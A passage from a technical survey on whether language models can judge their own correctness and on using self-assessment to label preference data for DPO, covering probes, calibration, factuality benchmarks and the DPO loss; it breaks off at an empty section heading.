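AUROC gives a better comparison, but it also depends on how good each predictor is in general. Averaging the two self-predictions and the two cross-predictions cancels this difference, because each model appears once as a predictor in each average. When the predictor sees only the question, self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743. When it also sees the answer, the averages are 0.813 and 0.830. Self-prediction therefore scores about 0.01 higher than cross-prediction with only the question,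 and about 0.02 lower with the answer shown.

When the predictor can see the answer, its accuracy depends mostly on whether it can produce the right answer itself. Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did, and the gap was larger between models of different sizes. Gemma 3 4B correctly judged 68.7% of its own answers after training, while Gemma 3 27B correctly judged 83.1% of the 4B model's answers.

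Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models, including its own, to produce what they call a generalized correctness model. On Qwen3-8B's own answers, this model had an AUROC of 0.867 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.021, compared with 0.835 and 0.035 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. Some of the gain may come from having eight times as many training examples. Even so, training on the other seven models' answers should have helped less if Qwen3-8B could directly detect whether its own answers were correct.

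Little of what the generalized model learned was specific to the model it was evaluating. In a version given only the question and the chosen letter, removing the name of the answering model lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. The generalized model also worked on models whose answers it had never trained on. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

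Moving to new questions affected calibration more than discrimination. After training on MMLU, the generalized model had about the same AUROC on TriviaQA (0.896) as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with the predictor's 0.023. Adjusting the model's confidence scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### Questions on which models disagree

The outsider test can miss private knowledge if the two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, even if their wrong answers differed.

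Suppose a target model and an outside model are both right on 60 of 100 questions and both wrong on 20, and only one of them is right on each of the other 20. A predictor that detects perfectly when the outside model will be right, and predicts the same result for the target model, would be correct on 80 questions without any information specific to the target. That high score on an ordinary test could hide a real advantage the target model has in predicting its own correctness.

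Ashuach and colleagues studied this with probes of hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. They recorded the hidden state $h$ at the last token of each question, before the model answered, and trained a simple classifier on it:

$$P(\text{target model answers correctly})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ and leaves the model itself unchanged. A self-probe uses the target model's own hidden states, while an external probe uses the hidden states of another model reading the same question. Both probes train on the same labels, which record whether the target model was right. If self-probes do better, the target model's states contain useful information that the other model's states lack.

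The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. Overall, self-probes had no reliable advantage over the best external probes. Gemma's self-probes did somewhat better on the factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' accuracy, so its advantage could come from a better representation of the questions.

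They then compared the probes only on disagreement subsets, the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, but still trained them on the full range of questions. In a disagreement subset, the target model is right exactly when the outside model is wrong, so an external probe trained there could have learned to detect the outside model's success and predict the opposite.

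On factual questions, self-probes beat external probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model can retrieve from memory, while success in mathematics depends more on the structure of the problem, which is available to any model.

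The gain on factual questions is small in absolute terms. A stricter comparison included the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible outside source. The original three models' self-probes led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and seven of the nine differences were statistically significant. The published percentages imply that the self-probes' AUROC was only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so they separated successes from failures little better than chance.

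Averaging over layers may hide some of the signal. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. In the same stricter comparison, using the best layer raised the advantage to between 0.03 and 0.08.

Disagreement subsets also put the outside model at a disadvantage, because its own knowledge misleads it on these questions. The imaginary predictor above would be wrong on all 20 questions where the models disagree. A gap on these questions is good evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model. But it overstates how much a user would gain from a self-probe on ordinary questions, where the gain was close to zero.

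Even a self-probe relies in large part on how familiar the subject is to the model. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave these to the target model and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54–75% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC. Someone who knew which topics a model handles well might therefore predict many of the same successes.

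### Using a model's track record

A model might also make better use of a record of its own past behavior than an outsider would. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on a range of behaviors, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They showed each model its measured rates in some situations and asked it to predict its rates in others. The average correlation between prediction and behavior was 0.19. An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records.

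The analyst may simply have been better at reading records than many of the models in the test. But the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's, which is harder to explain if they have special knowledge of themselves.

These predictions concern rates of behavior, not confidence in single answers. The part of the study closest to self-evaluation measured capability, and models largely do poorly on the same subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to a model. The average results of other models had a correlation of 0.83 with the target's results, while the target's own predictions from its record reached only 0.10. This part of the study provides little evidence about whether models have private knowledge, because almost none of the variation was specific to the model making the predictions.

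Evidence on other kinds of self-description is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to explain their decisions on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's profile. Other models then used each explanation to predict what the model that wrote it would decide in similar cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those of outside models that had made the same decision, even when the outside models were stronger. A model may therefore have useful information about how it reaches a decision without being able to tell whether the decision is correct.

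### What would count as self-knowledge

The experiments on correctness and track records set different standards:

| Experiment | What would count as self-knowledge |
|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | On unfamiliar topics, the model gives low confidence to questions it consistently gets wrong |
| Xiao and colleagues | The model predicts its own correctness better than an equally capable model with the same training data |
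| Ashuach and colleagues | The model's hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's do, on questions only one of them gets right |
| Blandfort and Pawar | The model predicts its behavior from its track record better than an outsider with the same record |

If a probe detects how settled a model's answer is, it can't find confident errors, so it fails the standard for Yax and colleagues' experiment. It might still pass Ashuach and colleagues' test if one model is settled on the right answer and the other is undecided.

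Song and colleagues' definition also considers how much computation is needed. On a multiple-choice question, an outsider with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate output consistency from a single run, so the model has no advantage in reporting it. On an open-ended question, the outsider might need ten or more sampled answers to estimate how much they vary. A model that could predict this variation before answering would provide the information with less computation, which could count as introspection under this definition.

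Labeling preference data requires a score for each answer, so the confidence scores of Yax and colleagues and the probes of Ashuach and colleagues are unsuitable, because both predict success before the model answers. Self-Knowledge Tuning trains a model to judge a particular answer. Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of judgment in the version of their experiment where the predictor saw the answer, and found that the model that knew the most about the subject was usually the best judge, whether or not it had written the answer.

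## Using self-assessment to label preference data for DPO

A model that can rank its own answers can label its own training data. Zhang and colleagues sample many answers to each prompt, score them with the evaluator produced by Self-Knowledge Tuning, and train the model to favor the higher-scoring answers. The evaluator and the generator start as separate copies of the same base model. The generator has not been tuned before this training, so it can learn from the evaluator only through the labels.

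### From sampled answers to preference pairs

For biographies, the pipeline has four steps:

1. The base model writes 30 biographies of the same person, with five example biographies in the prompt.
2. As described for Self-Eval, GPT-3.5 splits each biography into claims, usually 20 to 30, and turns them into questions. The tuned evaluator scores each claim, and a program averages the scores.
3. The program ranks the 30 biographies, marks a fixed share at the top as preferred, and pairs each of these with each of the others.
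4. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the base model on the pairs.

Short answers need no splitting or averaging, since the evaluator can score each one directly.

With $M$ answers and a preferred share $\alpha$, each prompt yields

$$\alpha M\times(1-\alpha)M-K$$

preference pairs, where $K$ is the number of pairs with equal scores. Ten answers with the top 30% preferred give 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, less any ties. Zhang and colleagues preferred the top 30% for LLaMA 7B, the weaker of their two models, and the top 50% for Llama 2 7B. With 30 answers, that makes up to 189 and 225 pairs per prompt.

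Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once, and the evaluator scores these answers 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Pairing each of the top three answers with each of the other seven gives 21 pairs. Twelve of them pair "Canberra" with "Canberra" and are dropped as ties, and the other nine train the model to prefer "Canberra" to a wrong city. But if the evaluator gave "Sydney" 0.95, both "Sydney" answers would be in the top three. Fifteen pairs would remain after dropping ties, and 12 of them would train the model to prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra".

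The cutoff is relative, so the program still labels some answers "preferred" even when the model answers a prompt wrongly every time. The program can also pair two right answers. If "Canberra" scored 0.90 and "It's Canberra" scored 0.89, pairing them would teach the model only which wording to use.

The pipeline needs reference answers for Self-Knowledge Tuning, and it also relies on GPT-3.5 and on GPT-4, which wrote the example biographies. GPT-3.5 seems to perform well. Zhang and colleagues checked 208 claims from ten biographies and found eight ambiguous claims and no faulty questions.

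However, the preparation takes many model calls. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, count about two GPT-3.5 calls and one evaluator call per claim. For 30 biographies of one person, with 25 claims each, that is 1,500 calls to GPT-3.5 and 750 to the evaluator.

### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model on preference pairs and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss can replace both stages. They start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is a high reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model for that goal has a known form:

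$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Bigl(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Bigr)$$

It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But a standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards. It finds the probability that someone prefers one answer to another by applying the logistic function $\sigma$ to that difference. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains for each answer is the change in its log-probability since training began:

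$$\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss compares this change for the preferred answer and the rejected one:

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | The prompt |
| $y_w$, $y_l$ | The preferred answer ("winner") and the rejected one ("loser") |
| $\pi_\theta$ | The model in training, with parameters $\theta$ |
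| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | A frozen copy of the model from before training |
| $\beta$ | The strength of the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over all preference pairs |

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $\rho$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63 with $\beta=0.1$, a common choice. The probability of a long text can change much more. If each of a biography's 200 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the whole text becomes about 17,000 times more probable.

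Each pair's gradient has a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks toward 0 as the model separates the two answers. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer's log-probability drops further.

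The loss for Self-Knowledge Tuning has the same shape, with "A" and "B" in place of the two answers, $\beta=1$ and no reference model.

DPO uses only the order of the evaluator's scores, so a pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 counts as much as one with 0.90 and 0.10. For short answers, the evaluator therefore only needs to discriminate between answers to the same question, and its calibration makes no difference.

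Calibration matters for biographies because the program averages the claims' confidence scores before it ranks the texts. Suppose one biography has two claims with confidence 0.98 and 0.40, and another has two with 0.70 each. The averages are 0.69 and 0.70, so the second biography ranks higher. An overconfident evaluator might instead give the first biography's claims 0.99 and 0.65, and the second's 0.80 each. The claims stay in the same order, but the averages become 0.82 and 0.80, so the first biography ranks higher. With perfect calibration, the average confidence equals the expected share of true claims, which is the right quantity to rank by if the goal is accuracy.

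### Results for the Llama models

Zhang and colleagues trained on very few prompts. For TruthfulQA, they used 41 questions for training and 735 for testing. For biographies, they used 50 people for training and 100 for testing.

They graded the short answers with a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had trained to judge truthfulness and informativeness. For biographies, they report FActScore, the percentage of a text's separate factual claims that a reference source supports. The table's counts of right and wrong claims are averages per biography.

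| Labels for DPO | Multiple choice | Short answers: truthful | Truthful and informative | Right claims | Wrong claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | | | | |
| None (base model) | 28.90% | 50.41% | 39.04% | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.54% |
| Untuned evaluator | 43.15% | 44.52% | 41.10% | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.73% |
| Tuned evaluator | 44.10% | 55.07% | 53.42% | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.50% |
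| **LLaMA 7B** | | | | | | |
| None (base model) | 25.60% | 30.40% | 26.90% | 7.70 | 16.92 | 30.72% |
| Untuned evaluator | 36.59% | 42.88% | 41.51% | 6.21 | 13.19 | 31.33% |
| Tuned evaluator | 45.48% | 47.40% | 45.75% | 8.54 | 13.49 | 38.28% |

The multiple-choice gain is the largest in the table, but it is the least informative about the model's own answers, because the benchmark supplies the options and the model samples none. The researchers treated the evaluator's top option as the preferred one and trained the model to label it "True" and the others "False". At test time, the trained model chose the option with the highest P(True), whereas the base model's 28.90% comes from comparing the probabilities of the options' text.

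Part of the gain therefore comes from the new way of choosing. In the earlier tests without DPO, which used slightly more questions, choosing by P(True) already gave 32.6% before Self-Knowledge Tuning and 44.0% after it. The DPO-trained generator thus did no better than the evaluator that had labeled its data. For Llama 2 7B, labels from the untuned evaluator worked almost as well, with a difference of about seven questions out of 735, so accurate labels can't explain most of that model's improvement. Practice with the True/False format may explain some of it.

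Short answers are a better test, because the model has to write them. Label quality mattered a great deal here. With labels from the untuned evaluator, Llama 2 7B's truthfulness fell from 50.41% to 44.52%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative still rose slightly, because the model gave fewer replies like "I have no comment", which count as truthful but not informative. Such replies fell from about 11% of the base model's answers to about 3% after this training. Training with labels from the tuned evaluator raised both measures.

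Training on the tuned evaluator's labels also worked better than two methods that change how a model computes its answers without preference training. LLaMA 7B's answers were truthful and informative 43.5% of the time with inference-time intervention, which shifts the model's internal activations, and 40.8% of the time with DoLa, which contrasts the outputs of different layers. Both methods need labeled examples from the task.

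In the biographies, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose by six percentage points, but the number of wrong claims also rose, from 12.65 to 14.44 per biography. The texts grew from about 21 claims to 27, and about two-thirds of the added claims were right. That share is higher than the base model's average, which is why FActScore rose, but a reader who wants as few false statements as possible would be worse off. The untuned evaluator's labels gave the fewest wrong claims, 11.17, with slightly fewer right ones than the base model. On LLaMA 7B, the tuned evaluator's labels increased the number of right claims and reduced the number of wrong ones.

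All these figures are averages over three runs, but Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With only 100 people in the biography test, a difference of two points could easily be noise.

### Labels from sampling agreement

The main competing method in these experiments is FactTune, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024). It also samples answers, splits them into claims with GPT-3.5, turns the claims into questions and trains with DPO. One version, FactTune-MC, labels the sampled answers by how consistently a model answers those questions. The model answers each question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of these responses that fall in the largest matching group.

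This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, regardless of which answer the claim gave. Suppose a biography gives the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1953, but the model says 1955 in 14 of its 20 attempts. The claim scores 0.7, as it would if the biography had said 1955. FactTune-MC therefore favors biographies that keep to questions the model answers consistently, while Self-Eval can mark down an individual claim. Another version of FactTune uses the sum of the squared shares of each answer, which is 0.58 if the other six attempts all say 1953. That score doesn't depend on the claim's answer either, and it performed about as well.

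Zhang and colleagues ran FactTune-MC on their own biography prompts:

| Labels for DPO | Llama 2 7B: right claims | Wrong claims | FActScore | LLaMA 7B: right claims | Wrong claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement (FactTune-MC) | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.71% | 10.98 | 21.33 | 30.92% |
| Untuned evaluator | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.73% | 6.21 | 13.19 | 31.33% |
| Tuned evaluator | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.50% | 8.54 | 13.49 | 38.28% |

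Without tuning, self-evaluation yields a barely higher FActScore than sampling agreement. It leads by four to seven points only after Self-Knowledge Tuning, and FactTune-MC had no comparable set of marked answers. The comparison therefore supports training an evaluator on marked answers, but not the broader claim that asking a model about its answers works better than counting how often they agree.

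Zhang and colleagues also tested two other ways to label preferences on TruthfulQA, both based on agreement among sampled answers. In the first, they grouped the answers by meaning and labeled those in the largest group as preferred. In the second, they had GPT-3.5 pick the most consistent answer and labeled the group containing that answer as preferred.

| Labels for Llama 2 7B | Multiple choice | Short answers: truthful | Truthful and informative |
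|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 42.47% | 44.38% | 42.33% |
| Most consistent answer | 40.55% | 44.66% | 43.84% |
| Tuned evaluator | 44.10% | 55.07% | 53.42% |

Zhang and colleagues write that both variants improve factuality over the base models, but for Llama 2 7B the improvement depends on the measure. Both variants lowered the truthfulness of its short answers below the base model's 50.41%, much as the untuned evaluator did. Agreement labels can't identify a misconception that a model repeats consistently.

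### Own labels against outside labels

Tian and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of the two kinds of label. In FactTune-FS, a smaller language model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the share of supported claims becomes the score. The rest of the procedure stays the same. They used 288 people for training, with ten biographies each, and formed all 45 possible pairs per person. They also trained models on questions about medical conditions. For Llama 2 7B, the results were:

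| Training | Biographies: right claims | Wrong claims | Share right | Medical answers: right claims | Wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.47 | 6.49 | 68.7% | 10.68 | 6.22 | 62.7% |
| DPO, sampling agreement | 11.74 | 3.51 | 78.3% | 12.94 | 5.26 | 70.6% |
| DPO, Wikipedia check | 19.32 | 2.76 | 88.0% | 13.29 | 2.97 | 80.9% |

These percentages can't be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the people in the biographies and the starting models differ.

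Training on agreement labels removed nearly half of the wrong claims from the biographies, but also some right ones. Training on Wikipedia labels removed more of the wrong claims and added many right ones. The experiment may exaggerate this gap, both because the researchers graded the results with the same kind of Wikipedia check that had produced the Wikipedia labels, and because the agreement labels always came from LLaMA 7B's answers, so they weren't strictly self-annotated when Llama 2 7B was being trained. When LLaMA 7B itself was trained, accuracy on biographies was about the same with agreement labels (81.9%) as with Wikipedia labels (81.2%), though agreement labels led to a third fewer right claims.

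A model that had already gone through preference training gained less. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, agreement labels raised accuracy from 77.4% to 79.5% on biographies and from 61.9% to 62.7% on medical questions. Wikipedia labels raised accuracy to 82.1% on biographies and 66.7% on medical questions.

Whatever the source of the labels, it seems important that the model writes the answers itself. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. An obvious way to get better training examples is to let the model consult retrieved Wikipedia passages while it writes. Biographies written this way had a FActScore of 55.4%, against 39.1% for those written from memory. But when the researchers used them as preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as rejected answers, DPO made the model far worse:

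| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Right claims | Wrong claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Own answers with higher FActScore | Own answers with lower FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| Answers written with retrieved passages | Own answers | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that training a model on answers containing facts it doesn't know teaches it to state unfamiliar things. The model may learn to produce the kind of detail found in retrieved passages without having those passages to draw on.

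This suggests that self-annotation may have an advantage. Outside labels reward every true claim, including lucky guesses. If a model guesses a birthday at random and is right, a Wikipedia check marks that answer as better than the other sampled answers, and DPO then encourages the model to state dates it doesn't know. A good self-evaluator would give all the guesses low confidence. The advantage is plausible but seems too small to settle which labels are better, since Wikipedia labels did at least as well as agreement labels in nearly all of Tian and colleagues' comparisons.

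Self-annotation also works without a suitable reference text, and it keeps private material away from outside services if the model can split its own answers into individual claims. But the labels reflect any false claims the evaluator rates as true, and training can then reinforce those errors.

Labels from outside the model have errors too. Lin and colleagues ranked answers twice, by the number of errors their automatic fact-checker found and by the number human annotators found. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

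Experiments by Lin and colleagues with Llama 2 70B show a drawback of training for factuality that tests on biographies and trivia alone can't reveal. Training on preference pairs for factuality raised FActScore on biographies from 44.7% to 47.1%, but in a test of instruction following, the model won only 40.8% of comparisons with one trained on instruction-following pairs. The instruction-following model wrote longer biographies and had a FActScore of 42.3%. In their full method, Lin and colleagues combined both kinds of pair and used factual labels only for prompts that call for facts. They also changed the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO, so that the model learned factual answers from its own samples. The final model reached a FActScore of 47.9% and won 51.2% of the instruction-following comparisons.

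### Judging with evidence, and judging claim by claim

A model can also judge its own answers without relying on its memory. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), a model splits its answer into claims and compares each one with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It also rates how informative each claim is, so that it can't get a high reward just by saying little. Reinforcement learning then rewards or penalizes the model at the end of each claim.

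The training is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from new answers it writes as training proceeds. The DPO methods above instead learn from a fixed set of answers that the model wrote before training, which may no longer resemble what it writes later.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information. The model's FActScore on biographies, which were not part of the training, rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. FactTune with DPO reached 50.6% with the same model. Wen and colleagues' model also declined more biography prompts after training, responding to 79% instead of 84%.

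They then tried different judges while training Llama 3.1 8B. The average score over three test sets was 68.6% when the current model judged its own answers, 67.5% with a frozen copy of it as judge, 67.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and 66.3% with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A model of this size can therefore judge its own claims about as well as a similar model can, at least when it is given the evidence. Self-Eval is harder because the model has to recall the evidence from memory.

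Wen and colleagues also compared rewards for whole answers, sentences and claims. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on average with one reward per answer, 66.9% with one per sentence and 68.6% with one per claim. Zhang and colleagues' pipeline has the same weakness as a single reward per answer, because it averages the confidences it computes for each claim. DPO therefore raises the probability of the whole preferred biography, including its false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) applies DPO only to the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. A separate model labels each sentence.

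### Correcting ordinary preference data

Most preference data reflects general quality, and people often prefer a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) try to repair such data with outside labels. Their method, F-DPO, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to mark every answer in an existing set of preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, a program swaps them. The researchers also add pairs with invented errors.

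The loss then demands a wider separation when only the rejected answer is hallucinated. If $m=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$, as in the DPO loss, the new loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 for such pairs and 0 for all others, and $\lambda$ is the extra separation. The main experiments use $\lambda=100$, which is a very large value. With $\beta=0.1$, an ordinary pair has almost no weight left once $m$ reaches 50 (0.007), but a pair with the extra term still has nearly full weight (0.993).

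Chaduvula and colleagues tested F-DPO on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It reduced the share of hallucinated answers below the base model's in six of them, most notably in Qwen3-8B, where the share fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. In the seventh, Gemma 2 2B, the share rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. Ordinary DPO on the same data raised the share in five of the seven models.

GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded these results, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that it accepts. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human verdicts on a sample (a correlation of 0.8). The gain was smaller on TruthfulQA, which has its own reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice score there rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

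Zhang and colleagues use a relative cutoff, which can mark a wrong answer as preferred just because the others scored lower. In a related experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues removed all pairs in which both answers were hallucinated, about a fifth of the data. The share of hallucinated answers then rose in three of five models and fell in two. Such pairs don't seem to consistently harm models, perhaps because models still learn something from them about other aspects of quality.

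### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have published an independent run of Zhang and colleagues' full pipeline on a newer model. Terven and colleagues trained an evaluator with the same kind of loss on Qwen3-14B, but used it to withhold answers, not to label preference data. Chaduvula and colleagues list the method among related work without testing it. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare the method with their own but report that its code was unavailable. They also mistakenly describe its main version as checking claims against retrieved documents.

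Chen and colleagues' own method, ACPO, is the closest available test of whether self-annotated data helps later models. It uses agreement among sampled answers and needs neither GPT-3.5 nor reference texts. The model answers each question 30 times, and a program splits the answers into sentences. A small language model then groups sentences with similar meanings. Each sentence adds one point to its answer's score if its group has at least two members and subtracts one point if it stands alone. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a single preference pair.

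The researchers trained two models on 2,097 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. They compared ACPO with FactAlign, which gets its training labels by checking answers against Wikipedia. The table gives FActScore, with the average number of claims per answer in brackets.

| Model and test | Before training | FactAlign (outside labels) | ACPO (own labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
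| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% (121.2) | 83.3% (119.9) | 82.1% (143.8) |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% (61.0) | 57.1% (56.7) | 58.0% (68.0) |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0% (90.2) | 81.2% (113.8) | 84.6% (70.7) |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% (88.4) | 47.1% (100.9) | 51.8% (67.1) |

ACPO beat the outside labels in three of the four comparisons. That differs from Tian and colleagues' result, but FactAlign also uses a different training algorithm, so the labels may not account for this.

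These gains look different when measured in errors per biography, which is roughly the number of claims multiplied by the share that are unsupported. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B went from about 27 wrong claims to 29. Llama 2 7B also made more errors after Zhang and colleagues' training. Phi-3 Mini went from about 52 wrong claims to 32 and lost only about two correct ones.

The scoring rule probably explains why one model's answers got longer and the other's got shorter. ACPO adds up points instead of averaging them, so a long answer scores well if most of its sentences recur in other samples. Phi-3 Mini's samples were less consistent with each other, so each extra sentence was more likely to lose a point, and the preferred answers were often the short ones.

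## How preference training changes calibration, and how it is repaired

Training a model on preference pairs can make its answers more accurate while making its confidence less reliable. Zhang and colleagues don't show whether this happened to their generator, because after Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) they graded only its answers and didn't test whether its confidence matched its success rate. Their one calibration curve is for the evaluator.

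Their multiple-choice training gives some reason to doubt that it did. The "True" and "False" labels did not reflect how unsure the evaluator was, and its top option on TruthfulQA was right only about 44% of the time. A generator that learned to repeat these labels with full certainty would assign a confidence near 1 to answers that are usually wrong.

A user who instead keeps the evaluator to score the generator's new answers may get scores that are too high. The evaluator was trained on the base model's answers, and DPO makes the generator more likely to produce answers that the evaluator rates highly, including those it overrates.

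### Why DPO can spoil calibration

In the DPO loss, let $m$ be the change in the preferred answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's. The loss treats $\sigma(\beta m)$ as the probability that the preferred answer wins a comparison. To bring that probability to 95% with $\beta=0.1$, the gap must be

$$m=\frac{1}{0.1}\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 29.4$$

The ratio of the two answers' probabilities then has to grow by a factor of $e^{29.4}$, or about six trillion. For two 200-token biographies, this requires only a small change per token, such as making each token about 8% more probable in one and 7% less probable in the other. If the answers are single letters, the whole change falls on one token.

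More generally, suppose answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ in a share $q$ of comparisons. The loss for this pair is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the resulting share of probability for $y_1$, out of the total for both answers, if the two start out equally probable.

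| Comparisons won by $y_1$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.9997 |
| 95% | 0.95 | more than 0.9999 | more than 0.9999 |

Only the $\beta=1$ column matches the share of comparisons won. Self-Knowledge Tuning uses $\beta=1$ and no reference model, so its loss directly fits the model's confidence in a verdict. Ordinary DPO fits the probability that an answer wins a comparison, which Xie and colleagues point out is different from the probability that the model produces that answer.

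If the same answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. In practice, developers stop training long before a model reaches that extreme, so the table shows which way and how strongly training pushes the model more than where the model ends up.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem with opinions in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a model trained only to maximize a reward that reflects this preference would always give the majority's answer. The researchers call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

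The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model does not prevent it. As the formula above shows, the reference model's probabilities carry over to the trained model, so an answer that starts with almost no probability tends to keep almost none, even if the reward reflects people's preferences perfectly. When the researchers drew two random responses to the same prompt from Llama 2 7B, the model often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect differences in length are partly responsible, since longer texts usually have much lower probabilities.

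The probability a model gives an answer should match the share of people who hold that view if the question is about opinion, and the model's success rate if it is factual. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that collapse on opinions carries over to factual answers, so a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses does the same with the options of a multiple-choice question, whether or not its choice is right.

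This explanation is plausible, but there are others. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes overconfidence to instruction tuning and synthetic training data, and other work that attributes it to reward models favoring confident responses regardless of correctness. DPO has no separate reward model, but the people or models that label its pairs could have the same bias.

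### Repair by supervised fine-tuning

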